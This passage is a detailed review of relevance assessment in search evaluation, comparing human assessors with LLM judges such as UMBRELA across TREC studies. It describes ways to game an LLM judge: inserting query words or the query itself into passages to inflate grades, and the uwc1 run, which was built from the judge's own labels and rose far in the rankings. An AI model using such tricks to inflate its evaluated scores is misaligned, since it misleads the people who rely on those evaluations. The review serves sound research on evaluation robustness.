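With 50 queries, the standard deviation of the averaged noise is 0.028. A's lead is 1.77 times as large, so if the averaged noise follows a normal distribution, it puts B first about 4% of the time. With 200 queries, the standard deviation is 0.014, and B comes first about once in 5,000 evaluations. The individual labels are as unreliable as before, but averaging over more queries reduces the noise.

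By the same formula, if A's true lead is only 0.01, B comes first 36% of the time with 50 queries. Reducing that to 4% takes 1,250 queries, because a lead one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many. This example includes only noise from assessors. The choice of queries also affects the scores, and *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) describes it as the largest source of variation in this kind of experiment.

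### When the errors favour one system

Averaging removes noise only if the noise favours neither system. Suppose the assessors also slightly prefer the kind of document that B returns, which adds 0.06 to B's score relative to A's on every query. A's true lead of 0.05 then becomes a measured deficit of 0.01. The table shows how often B ranks first.

| Queries | B ranks first, no bias | B ranks first, bias of 0.06 towards B |
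|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 64% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 76% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 94% |

Adding queries makes the result more certain, even when the bias has made it wrong. A significance test doesn't help, because the usual tests account only for chance in the choice of queries and treat the labels as fixed. With enough queries, B's lead would be statistically significant even though it comes from the bias.

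How close human assessors come to this depends on whether their disagreements are related to the systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that they are. When the query's author had accepted a document, a second assessor almost always accepted it too if many systems had ranked it near the top, but was as likely as not to reject it if systems had ranked it low. In the rare cases where the author had rejected a document that systems ranked near the top, the second assessor was very likely to accept it.

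The experimenters then flipped labels again with probabilities that depended on a document's rank. The simulated scores came much closer to the real ones, with a typical error of 0.015, compared with 0.114 for random flipping at rates set for each query. But tau fell from 0.92 to 0.87. Their explanation is that a document returned by many systems is more likely to keep or gain a "relevant" label, which helps systems that resemble the others and hurts unusual ones, such as runs people put together by hand. It isn't clear how much this happens with real assessors. Tau for the real assessors was higher, at 0.938, but it comes from mixed sets that share some of their labels.

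A moderate tau is also easy to get because similar systems tend to reinforce one another. Soboroff and colleagues (2001) labeled documents as relevant at random, and the resulting ranking of systems still correlated moderately with the ranking from human labels.

The bias is easier to see when people help to produce a run. In the interactive task of TREC's Legal track, the topic authority defined what counted as relevant. Teams applied that definition to the documents, some by training software on their own decisions, and assessors then judged the results. Oard and colleagues (2008) found that correcting the assessors' errors changed the teams' relative scores substantially. A team whose reading of the definition happens to match the assessor's will benefit repeatedly across the documents, so a larger sample won't remove the advantage.

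### Lenient and non-expert assessors

Carterette and Soboroff tested the effect of large, systematic errors by some assessors. They used the methods of TREC's Million Query track, which spreads its judging over many queries with few labels for each. Averages stayed reliable, but the errors could greatly change the ranking of systems. According to the summary in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, simulated "liberal" assessors, who accept too many documents, disrupted the ranking, while "conservative" ones, who accept too few, left it stable. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Evaluating Information Retrieval Systems With Multiple Non-Expert Assessors*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations on two datasets.

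This asymmetry makes sense because relevant documents are rare. If 82 of the 1,000 documents in a pool are relevant, about the average share in TREC-4, a conservative assessor who misses 20% of them loses 16, but the 66 that remain are all correct. A liberal assessor who wrongly accepts 20% of the nonrelevant documents adds 184. These make up 69% of the documents labeled relevant, so systems get most of their credit for retrieving them. For anyone hiring assessors, or choosing a model to replace them, a judge that accepts too readily is therefore a bigger worry than one that rejects too readily at the same error rate.

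Judges' expertise can also affect how systems rank. Bailey and colleagues found that their two classes of expert judge ranked the runs similarly, but non-experts ranked them differently. One possible reason is that non-experts rely more on visible cues, such as words shared with the query, and some systems rely on the same cues. That would be a bias of the kind in the table, but the difference in rankings doesn't prove it.

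These results limit how far Voorhees's finding extends. All 14 TREC-4 assessors worked for the same organisation under the same rule, so swapping one for another is a much smaller change than swapping an expert for an amateur.

### Changing what counts as relevant

The order of systems can also change when the standard for relevance changes. Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, tested the search engine industry's argument that, because the web is so large, engines should get credit only for highly relevant pages. Assessors in TREC's web track graded pages on a three-point scale and also picked the best page or pages for each query. Counting only the highly relevant pages changed how the runs compared, which suggests that some techniques are better at finding excellent pages and others at finding acceptable ones.

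In this case a different order needn't be an error, because the two standards measure different abilities. But the stricter standard was also less stable. With few highly relevant pages per query, each label has more influence on the score. Assessors often disagreed about which page was best, and scores based on best pages varied widely between assessors. If only one page counts, a system that ranks it first can drop from a perfect score to zero when another assessor picks a different page. Voorhees found that discounted cumulative gain, the basis of nDCG, was more stable, because it gives highly relevant pages more weight but still uses all the labels.

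Harter also asked for evaluations that are sensitive to differences between individuals and reflect real users, which a stable ranking doesn't provide. For the dysarthria query, suppose system A finds plain explanations for worried relatives and system B finds technical summaries for clinicians. If most assessors imagine a relative, A will win on nearly every mixed set and the swap probability will be close to zero, even though every clinician would be better off with B. A stable order means that the average opinion of these assessors is well measured, but not that the winner suits a particular user.

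### The test repeated on a modern collection

TREC-4's systems mostly matched words. Many current systems learn from relevance labels, or from other systems that did, so labels can influence the runs as well as the scores. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* raised a version of this problem long ago. After reporting the 0.938 figure, it asks how filtering systems, which have a strong learning component, would be affected.

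Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's procedure on the 43 queries of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. They used three sets of labels, the original set and two more from their two new annotators per query. From these they drew 10,000 mixed sets and scored systems on each by nDCG@10. The systems included the track's original runs and others built after the original labels were public.

The order of systems mostly held again, despite the low agreement on individual passages. Compared with the ranking from the original labels, the mean tau was 0.897 (about 5% of pairs swapped) when the mixed sets could include original labels and 0.879 (about 6%) when they contained only new ones. Whether this is worse than in the 1990s depends on the baseline. Parry and colleagues list a correlation of 0.890 for the older study, which would mean no decline, but NIST's figure of 0.938 would mean that only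 3% of pairs were swapped in that study. The runs, the measure and the number of queries also differ, so the comparison can't show much beyond a rough similarity.

Absolute scores generally fell under the new labels, but not equally for all systems. Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most, while word-matching systems stayed about where they were. An LLM-based system and a smaller neural system sometimes swapped places often even though their nDCG scores were far apart. Under the averaging argument, a large gap should make swaps rare, so these swaps suggest that the new labels systematically favoured or penalised some systems across many queries.

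Some of the changes in rank between the old and new labels are hard to explain. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder results from BM25, a standard word-matching method, fell significantly in rank. Their ranks changed less when they reordered results from ColBERT, a neural search model. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on an LLM's rankings, often rose. Parry and colleagues attribute this to positional bias, a model's tendency to be influenced by the starting order of the passages it reads, and point out that RankZephyr's training was meant to reduce it. But a system's output is the same whichever labels score it. Positional bias can explain why GPT-4o produced a poor ranking from a poor starting list, but not, on its own, why that ranking looked better under the old labels than under the new ones.

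The other explanation they consider is overfitting. Researchers have used this collection so heavily that 32 papers at two 2024 conferences cited it. If they keep the designs that score well and train new models on the output of old ones, the field may gradually adapt to one assessor's reading of each query, even if nobody trains on the labels directly. RankZephyr's gains count against a simple version of this story, in which every system descended from an LLM is overfitted. (Whether labels from an LLM favour systems built on one is a separate question, since all the labels here came from people.)

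### A ceiling set by human disagreement

Parry and colleagues also scored their annotators as if they were search systems. They sorted the passages for each query by the new annotators' grades, then scored this ordering against the original labels. nDCG@10 was 0.81 using the average of the two annotators' grades, 0.79 using the higher grade and 0.76 using the lower. Although the annotators had read every passage they ranked, they fell short of 1, mainly because they and the original assessor disagreed about what the query meant or how good a passage had to be.

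The leading systems, RankZephyr and RankGPT (which uses a GPT model to order passages), reach 0.78 to 0.80 when they start from a good enough list. The margin of error on the human score is about 0.05, so scores on this collection no longer separate the best systems from people, and they barely separate those systems from each other. If the noise is as large as in the earlier example, a system with a true lead of 0.02 would score below its rival about a quarter of the time over 43 queries.

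A system that scored well above 0.81 would have to predict the original assessor's preferences better than two other people could. Parry and colleagues suggest that such a score may be a sign of overfitting, and in 2025 they knew of no system that had reached it. But 0.81 is only a rough limit. Averaging two people's grades worked better than taking the higher or the lower one, so averaging more people's grades might raise the limit. The annotators also had to guess each searcher's purpose, and a system trained on millions of real searches could be better at guessing the usual purpose. A score of 0.85 would be a reason to re-judge the collection with new assessors before treating the score as an improvement.

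The GPT-4o system that started from ColBERT's results matched the annotators only at the top of the list. In both its ranking and the annotators' averaged ranking, 71% of the first ten passages were relevant. Within the first 100, the system found 67% of all relevant passages and the annotators found 86%, even when both rankings contained only passages that somebody had judged. There is still room for improvement, but a measure that covers only the first ten passages can't detect it.

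### When the order can be trusted

Replacing one assessor with another is unlikely to change which system wins under these conditions:

- The disagreements between assessors are unrelated to which system returned a document.
- The evaluation averages over many queries.
- The true gaps between the systems are large compared with the noise that is left after averaging.
- The evaluation is used only to put systems in order, and nobody relies on the scores themselves.

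TREC-4 came fairly close to meeting all four conditions. Comparisons between two versions of one product often fail the condition about gaps. A reported hallucination rate fails the condition about order, no matter how many answers it is based on.

Whether disagreement is related to the system is the hardest condition to check, because a second assessor has to judge the same documents, though not all of them. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, re-judging 20 accepted and 20 rejected documents per query was enough for a model to predict the scores under a second assessor with a typical error of 0.018, compared with 0.015 when the model used all of the second assessor's labels. Experimenters can use such a model to simulate many assessors and include the variation between them in a significance test. The test will still miss any bias that both assessors share, because shared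 bias doesn't cause disagreement.

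## How closely do LLM judges of relevance match human assessors?

LLM judges disagree with human assessors about many individual passages, but they usually rank search systems in nearly the same order. People also disagree with each other about passages, so the fairest comparison is with a second person who judges the same material, though few studies include one.

### What the model sees

Most of the evidence comes from UMBRELA, which grades one passage at a time from 0 to 3, or from prompts like it. At TREC 2024, UMBRELA used GPT-4o with a prompt that contained no worked examples. The prompt included instructions to weigh the searcher's intent, how well the passage matched it, and how trustworthy the passage was. The model had to return the grade without any reasoning, so nobody can check whether it followed these steps.

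One of the 2024 queries was "what is vicarious trauma and how can it be coped with?" A list of trauma clinics would get a 1, since it is related but answers nothing. A paragraph on coping inside a long article about nursing careers would get a 2, because the answer is buried. A passage entirely about vicarious trauma that defines it but ignores coping could get a 3, the top grade, because this version of the prompt requires only that the passage be dedicated to the query and answer it at least partly. The line between 2 and 3 therefore depends more on focus than on completeness. NIST's assessors have the same room to interpret these definitions.

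### The first results

In early 2023, Faggioli and colleagues ran a pilot with GPT-3.5 and YouChat, both now long out of date. On full-length documents from TREC-8, GPT-3.5 agreed with the assessors on 90% of the documents they had rejected but only 47% of those they had accepted. YouChat did barely better than chance there, with a kappa of 0.07. On short web passages, it instead accepted too many, including 42 of 100 irrelevant passages along with 96 of 100 that had the top grade.

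They then had GPT-3.5 re-judge the whole pool of TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, 10,828 passages, for about $112. With the four grades merged into relevant and not relevant, kappa was 0.26. The model looks poor beside the 0.52 that Faggioli and colleagues cite for two groups of human assessors in an older study, but their counts can also be used to measure overlap. The model and the assessors both accepted 1,433 passages, the model alone 1,262, and the assessors alone 1,994.

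overlap = 1,433 / (1,433 + 1,262 + 1,994) ≈ 0.31

That is at the low end of the usual range for agreement between two people. When academics re-judged the 2019 edition of the same track for Parry and colleagues, their kappa with the original labels was only 0.28 to 0.31. The comparison is rough because the pools differ, but GPT-3.5 may have agreed with the original labels almost as well as a second person would on this kind of material. The same run came first under both sets of labels.

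Thomas and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to judge 3,000 documents from TREC's 2004 Robust track. Their best prompt reached a kappa of 0.64, above the 0.58 that another study had found for people re-judging Robust documents in a controlled lab. Two things probably inflated the model's score. The sample had equal numbers of documents from each of three grades, so two-thirds were relevant, compared with about 6% of the judged documents in the full collection. At the same error rates, kappa would probably be lower on the full collection's mix. The labels had also been public for well over a decade, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

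The same paper reports a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that measured accuracy against searchers' own feedback on their results. Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate, at a twentieth of the crowd workers' cost. This is the strongest early evidence for LLM judges because the standard came from the people who ran the searches. However, Microsoft was reporting on its own system and used the best prompt from private experiments.

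### TREC 2024: one judge, 77 runs

TREC was a harder test for UMBRELA because the queries were too new for their relevance labels to be in the model's training data. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's labels with NIST's on 77 runs from 19 teams. UMBRELA judged all 301 queries, and assessors judged 27 of them entirely by hand. For those 27 queries, the table gives the tau between the ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's labels and the ranking based on the assessors' labels. The last column gives the average tau when the runs are ranked on each query separately.

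| Measure | 27 queries | 18 queries | 9 queries | Single queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

(Recall@100 is the share of all known relevant passages that a run has in its first 100.)

A tau of 0.89 means that about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs (5.5%) are in opposite orders, compared with about 22% on a single query. Agreement rises with the number of queries, as expected if many of the judge's errors cancel out. Replacing the original assessors with other people gave a tau of 0.94 in Voorhees's experiment and 0.88 to 0.90 in Parry and colleagues'. UMBRELA's tau is within the range of these human results, but nobody re-judged the 2024 queries by hand, so it isn't known how well a second assessor would have done on them.

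UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. For the average query, the assessors gave 84 passages a 2 or 3, while UMBRELA gave 110 passages one of those grades. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave it to 384 that the assessors graded 2.

Some of these differences come from inference. For a query asking what change Marius made in the Roman empire, one passage gave clues that described Marius without naming him. UMBRELA identified him and gave the passage a 3, while the assessor gave it a 0. UMBRELA also gave a 3 to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs for a query about disposing of electronic devices, and the assessor again gave a 0. The assessors weren't always right, though. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage.

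### Did human help improve the labels?

The TREC 2024 organisers also tried two ways of combining the model with people. In one, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had graded 1 or higher, without its grades. In the other, they also saw the grades and could change them. Both methods cut the pool by about 40%. Upadhyay and colleagues found that neither produced a ranking of runs closer to the fully manual one than UMBRELA's labels alone did, and concluded that human involvement had no obvious benefit.

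This design provides little evidence for or against human help. UMBRELA's ranking and the manual ranking came from the same 27 queries, while the two assisted rankings came from different queries. Changing the queries can reorder runs even when the labels are perfect, so the comparison put the assisted methods at a disadvantage. They still matched the manual ranking about as well as UMBRELA did, which, if anything, favours human help.

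Showing the grades may also have influenced the assessors. On single queries, the tau between UMBRELA's ranking and theirs was 0.72 when they had seen its grades, 0.62 when they had seen only the filtered pool and 0.55 when they worked independently. The queries differed here too, but the pattern fits a tendency to accept a grade already on the screen. Clarke and Dietz have since disputed the broader claim that UMBRELA can replace assessors, partly because a search system can use the same kind of model that judges it.

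### TREC 2025: the same top ten in a different order

The next year's queries were several sentences long, and the judge was an ensemble of models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS. The overview by Upadhyay and colleagues reports high correlations between the judge's scores and the human assessors' across 22 queries, with much more scatter on individual queries. Based on the nDCG@30 scores it lists for 46 runs, the LLM and human rankings disagree on 41 of 1,035 pairs of runs, which gives a tau of about 0.92.

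The same ten runs lead both lists, but 11 of the 45 pairs within those ten are in opposite order, and tau is only 0.51. One run fell from fourth place to eighth, and another rose from ninth to fifth. Under the human labels, the runs in fourth to ninth place were within 0.013 of each other. That is a tiny gap for 22 queries, and a second assessor might have reordered them just as much. The judge therefore identified the leading group well but gave little reliable information about the order within it.

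TREC 2025 also had a separate task in which groups submitted relevance labels instead of search results. The best submissions had an "agreement fraction" with the assessors of 0.30 to 0.34. It would be natural to read this as the share of identical grades, but the overview doesn't define it, and the numbers fit that reading badly. One GPT-4.1 submission had a fraction of 0.21 and a kappa of 0.19. If the fraction is the observed agreement A in the formula for plain kappa, then

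E = (A − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.21 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.025

Two judges who pick from five grades at random would agree 20% of the time. Chance agreement of 2.5% would require the model and the assessors to use almost entirely different grades. The fraction may count something else, such as pairs of documents placed in the same order, or the kappa may be weighted.

The kappas were low. The highest was 0.21, and a submission labeled as an ensemble, which may be the one used to rank the runs, had 0.18.

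### How a poor match on labels can give a good ranking

Part of this comes from averaging over queries and from easy comparisons with weak runs, as it does for human assessors. LLM judges also benefit because much of their disagreement with people goes in one direction.

If a judge grades every passage exactly one point higher than the assessor does, none of their labels match, but the order of systems on any one query stays the same. nDCG counts the grade at position 1 in full and multiplies the grade at position 2 by 0.63, so one extra point at both positions adds 1.63 to every system's sum. If system A returns passages graded 2 and 1, and system B returns passages graded 1 and 0, A's sum rises from 2.63 to 4.26 and B's from 1 to 2.63. A leads by 1.63 both times, and it stays ahead after normalization because both systems' sums are divided by the same ideal sum.

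Real inflation can't be this even, because a passage already graded 3 can't be graded higher. The effect also depends on how the evaluation uses the grades. Precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, counts a passage as relevant only if its grade reaches a cutoff, so one extra grade can raise one system's precision without changing another's.

### Inflated grades

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured how much four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, inflated relevance scores on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had and only 5% to 12% lower. Most errors were small, such as grading an irrelevant passage 1 or 2. On a yes-or-no scale, the models still overrated 19% to 45% of passages.

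In Parry and colleagues' pilot, the original assessors gave the top grade sparingly, so part of this may be a difference in threshold. In the second experiment, the models chose the better of two passages and then chose again with the order reversed. The two choices contradicted each other in 24% to 45% of cases, which a difference in threshold can't explain. When a model chose consistently, it picked the passage with the higher human grade 85% to 93% of the time.

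The models were also about as confident when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they rightly accepted one. For the wrongly accepted passages, the average probability they assigned to their chosen grade was 0.87 to 0.99. An evaluator therefore can't use these probabilities to pick out doubtful labels for a person to check.

To find out what triggers a high grade, Yu and colleagues added a sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the models had rejected. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence stated that these orange fish keep getting bigger throughout their lives, without using the query's words. A second version mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together, without answering the query. The third version was the query itself.

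Adding the query to a passage often produced the top grade, and Gemma gave that grade to most of the passages. Mistral and Qwen were less affected. The meaningless sentence containing the query's words also raised grades, though hardly for Qwen. The sentence that answered the question usually got a 1 or 2, which Yu and colleagues interpret as the models failing to recognise relevance when the words don't match. That interpretation seems harsh for the 2s, since UMBRELA's scale gives a 2 to an answer hidden among other material.

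Length also affected grades. Passages tended to get lower grades after another model summarised them, even though that model had judged the meaning unchanged. Some of these drops may be deserved, because a summary can lose detail that a searcher needs.

If larger models share these biases, a system that returns long passages full of query words will score higher than it should, and adding queries won't fix that. But the experiments cover only small models, and the strongest of the four was the least affected by the lexical tricks.

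### Right answer, wrong passage

A judge can correctly accept a document without finding what makes it relevant. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested for this on a collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted all and only the relevant text. The models had to extract those passages from the articles the assessors had judged relevant.

About 53% to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted was text that people had highlighted, depending on the examples in the prompt. It found 67% to 84% of what they had highlighted. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got much of its coverage by marking large parts of the article. With one set of examples, it marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Precision was lower when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was scattered over several places.

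This is weaker evidence than the paper's subtitle, *Right for the Right Reason?*, might suggest. The relevance labels and the highlights came from separate prompts, so a bad highlight doesn't show why the model chose a label. The paper also has no second set of human highlights for comparison, and two people could easily disagree about where a relevant passage starts and ends.

LLM judges are often more lenient than human assessors, but not always. Llama accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked near the top. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 78% to 80% of those irrelevant articles, but also 28% to 39% of the relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini was stricter still. In the 2021 re-judging, GPT-3.5 was also stricter than the assessors. Anyone who plans to correct for leniency therefore has to measure it for the particular model and collection.

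Saha and colleagues also found only a weak link between Llama's errors and the number of query words in an article (a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28). That seems to contradict the goldfish experiment, but they looked only at irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly, most of which probably contained many query words already. The inserted sentences are a better test of cause and effect.

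### Small changes to the prompt

Thomas and colleagues built 32 versions of their prompt by switching five features on and off. With the same model and documents, agreement with human assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness raised kappa by 0.21 on average, and adding TREC's narrative raised it by 0.06. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and having it simulate five judges lowered it by 0.13.

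They then rewrote the best prompt in 42 ways without changing what it asked for. Kappa varied from 0.50 to 0.72, and the wording didn't predict which versions would do well. A single published figure for "GPT-4 as a judge" therefore depends on the prompt's exact wording, and a paraphrase could produce a very different one.

A prompt that does well on one set of documents tends to do well on others. Thomas and colleagues split their documents in half 1,000 times, picked the best of the 32 prompts on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen prompt beat the plainest one every time. Choosing a prompt this way requires reliable human labels, but a few hundred or a few thousand are enough.

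More reasoning and newer models don't reliably improve agreement with human assessors. In the TREC 2025 labeling task, the larger GPT-OSS model had a kappa of 0.17 with low reasoning effort, 0.21 with medium and 0.12 with high. A GPT-5 submission scored 0.10, while two GPT-4.1 submissions that also had each query broken into parts scored 0.14 and 0.19. Differences this small, on 22 queries, may be mostly noise. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results can't show how today's strongest models would do.

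### Significant differences that people didn't find

Researchers who rank systems usually also test whether the gap between two of them is statistically significant. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) checked whether LLM labels lead to the same conclusions about significance as human labels, using five years of the Deep Learning track. Assessors had judged some of each year's queries, and GPT-4 had labeled others.

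With equal numbers of queries and nDCG as the measure, GPT-4's labels reproduced 83% to 94% of the differences between systems that were significant under human labels. But they also produced a significant difference in 36% to 67% of the pairs that had none under human labels. Otero and colleagues call these false positives and conclude that LLMs aren't ready to replace human assessors.

The term "false positive" is accurate only if a non-significant result means there is no difference, but often it means there were too few queries to detect one. Suppose 100 pairs of systems have real differences that the test detects half of the time. On the first set of queries, about 50 pairs will be significant and 50 won't. On a second set, judged by the same perfect assessor, about 25 of the 50 non-significant pairs will be significant. By the paper's definition, that is a false-positive rate of 50%,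 although every label is correct and every difference is real.

The human and LLM labels cover different queries, so the 36% to 67% reflects both this effect and actual errors by GPT-4. Comparing two sets of human-judged queries would have separated the two. When Faggioli and colleagues used the same queries for both kinds of label, GPT-3.5's labels gave slightly fewer significant pairs than human labels (69% against 74% for nDCG@10), so there was no general tendency to find too many.

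The paper's other results are easier to interpret, although the change of queries affects them too. Tau for nDCG was 0.80 to 0.90, but a version of tau that weights swaps near the top more heavily was lower every year, at 0.77 to 0.85. In one year, 78% of runs changed position, and across the collections some runs moved by more than 40 places.

### Portuguese legal documents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English, much of it from web searches. Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, built a collection of 46 queries and 812 query-document pairs from the rules and regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four auditors who knew the material independently graded the pairs from 0 to 2. Their grades provide the human comparison that TREC 2024 lacks.

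DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a model developed for Brazilian Portuguese, agreed with human auditors less than the auditors agreed with each other. Agreement between two auditors ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 on a weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences in grade more heavily. Agreement between a model and an auditor ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. DeepSeek was the least lenient of the three models, and Sabiazinho-4 was at least as lenient as GPT-5 mini.

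Legitimate disagreement can't explain all of the gap. On 360 pairs, every auditor who gave a grade chose "irrelevant". DeepSeek agreed on about 77% of these, and GPT-5 mini on only 51% to 53%. The auditors had an advantage because they had helped to curate the collection and knew what people at the court usually look for. The models had only the query and the text of the document.

LLM and human judges again agreed much more closely on the rankings of 15 search systems than on the labels. For nDCG@10 and for a measure based only on the first relevant result, tau was often above 0.90, though the margins of error sometimes extended below that. Some LLM rankings were closer than a single auditor's to the ranking from the auditors' averaged grades, even though the average included that auditor's grades. Rankings based on precision and recall over the first ten results were less reliable, as expected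 when a judge counts borderline documents as relevant. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of the same word-matching method, so this test is narrower than one with 77 runs from 19 teams.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that chooses among options the user supplies instead of generating text. It costs far less to run than a large language model. On four collections, Jev gave the same grade as the reference labels for 53% to 65% of pairs. Human experts had labeled two of the collections, and on those two Jev's ranking of search systems matched the reference ranking with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93. Language models produced the reference labels for the other two, with an expert reviewing them in one case, so agreement there partly measures whether one model matches another.

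Fernandes and Pereira also report that at least 94% of Jev's grades were within one level of the reference. This is easy to achieve on a three-level scale, where a judge misses by more than one level only by calling a relevant document irrelevant or the reverse. A judge picking grades at random would be within one level at least two-thirds of the time.

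## What happens when the systems being scored use models like the judge?

Many search systems now end with a language model that reads the retrieved passages and sorts them by relevance. An LLM judge does nearly the same thing when it grades those passages. The evaluation is circular when the judge is also part of the system it scores, or when developers trained or tuned the system against the judge. The system then gets credit for agreeing with the judge even where the judge is wrong.

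There is good evidence that using a model like the judge can badly inflate a system's scores, and that a run designed to exploit the judge can rise far in the rankings. It is less clear how much this overlap distorts comparisons between ordinary systems.

### Scoring and ranking are the same task

Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a relevance judge and a search system both predict which documents are relevant to a query. An evaluation scores the system's predictions against the judge's, but the roles could be reversed, with the system's output treated as the truth and the judge being tested. Soboroff asks why a developer who believed that a model was a good judge wouldn't use it as the search system.

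A team can easily turn a judge into a search system by having it grade each passage in an existing list, then sorting the list by grade and keeping tied passages in their original order. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, point out that a team could pool the results of many search systems, run the judge on the pool and submit the judge's labels as a run. If the same judge then scores the runs, that run could get a perfect score however bad the labels are.

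*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares scoring a system with a model like the one it uses to counting BM25's ten highest-ranked documents as the relevant ones. BM25 would then have perfect precision over its first ten results, but that would not show that it works well.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight re-rankers, models that sort the results of a first search, as judges by converting their outputs into yes-or-no labels. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons against TREC's human labels, although the smallest had only 220 million parameters.

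### The ceiling on performance

Soboroff's main objection is that the judge limits what an evaluation can measure. The usual measures give their highest score to a ranking that puts every document the judge accepted ahead of every document it rejected. A system therefore loses points if it ranks a relevant document near the top when the judge has wrongly rejected it.

A ceiling on scores doesn't necessarily change the order of the systems below it. Suppose half of the candidate documents for a query are relevant, and the judge accepts 90% of the relevant ones and 10% of the others. Two systems choose documents independently of the judge's mistakes, while a third returns only documents that the judge accepts.

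| System | Returned documents that are relevant | Returned documents that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, weaker | 80% | 74% |
| Independent, stronger | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the judge | 90% | 100% |

The judge's errors narrow the gap between the two independent systems' scores, but the better one still scores higher. The copying system scores highest, although one in ten of its documents is irrelevant. The ranking is wrong because only the copying system shares the judge's mistakes.

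Soboroff predicts that newer, better models will score below the model that wrote the labels. This is true if the older model is itself one of the systems being scored, but the newer models can still outscore every other system in the table.

Human labels impose a ceiling too, as Soboroff acknowledges. A re-ranker called Rank1 may have run into it in the study by Meng and colleagues. Rank1 was the best of the re-ranker judges but scored poorly as a ranker under TREC's labels. On the 2019 queries, assessors had judged only 85% of the passages in the top ten of its smallest version, compared with 96% for a rival of the same size, and unjudged passages count as irrelevant. The difference between the two ceilings is that a developer can build GPT-4o into a search system but can't build in the assessor. (Developers can still tune a system to an assessor's published labels.)

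### Disagreement at the top of the table

Clarke and Dietz reanalysed the TREC 2024 comparison in which UMBRELA's ranking of runs had a tau of 0.89 with the assessors' ranking. Dropping the 15 weakest of the 75 runs lowered tau to about 0.84. Among the top 20 runs, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings put about 24% of pairs in opposite orders. UMBRELA's top run came fifth under the assessors' labels, and the assessors' top run came sixth under UMBRELA's.

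One defense of UMBRELA is that any judge, including a second person, would struggle to order the leading runs on only 27 queries. This defense is strong because new human assessors also changed the order of some leading systems in Parry and colleagues' study.

Clarke and Dietz partly concede this point in the January 2026 revision of their paper, where they say that some of the differences could be statistical noise. The revision still relies on the same 27 queries and gives no margins of error. They argue that the uncertainty is a reason not to replace human judges, which is a fair answer to Upadhyay and colleagues, who had concluded that UMBRELA could replace them. But a tau of 0.51 doesn't show that a different person would have done better. It is also little evidence about circularity, because few of the submitted runs used an LLM judge as a component.

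### A run designed to exploit the judge

The run uwc1, from Clarke's university, Waterloo, did this. The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. They ranked the passages first by these comparisons, then by grade, and last by position in the preliminary runs.

The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'. This is the best evidence of circularity in a real evaluation, though it comes from one run on 27 queries. The team designed the run in advance to exploit an automatic judge, so Clarke and Dietz didn't find it by searching 75 runs for an outlier. The drop of 23 places is also much larger than the differences of four or five places between the top runs' two rankings.

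Keeping the judge's prompt secret might not have helped, because the team used the same underlying model as UMBRELA but took their prompt from an earlier paper by Faggioli and colleagues.

The same team's second run, uwc2, re-ranked the track's baseline run with an LLM relevance prompt. Under human labels, the baseline came ninth and the re-ranked version fourth. Under UMBRELA's labels, they came seventh and third, so both sets of labels showed an improvement. A high score for an LLM-based system can therefore be deserved, but it's hard to tell uwc1 from uwc2 without human labels.

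### If every system used the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a year in which every team had added UMBRELA as its last step. They re-sorted each run by the grades UMBRELA had already given its passages, then scored the re-sorted runs twice, once with those same grades and once with the assessors' labels.

Re-ranking consistently improved the runs' scores under human labels, which is evidence that UMBRELA's grades contain real information about relevance. Dietz and colleagues agree, and encourage developers to use LLM judges inside their systems. Problems arise when the same grades are also used to score those systems.

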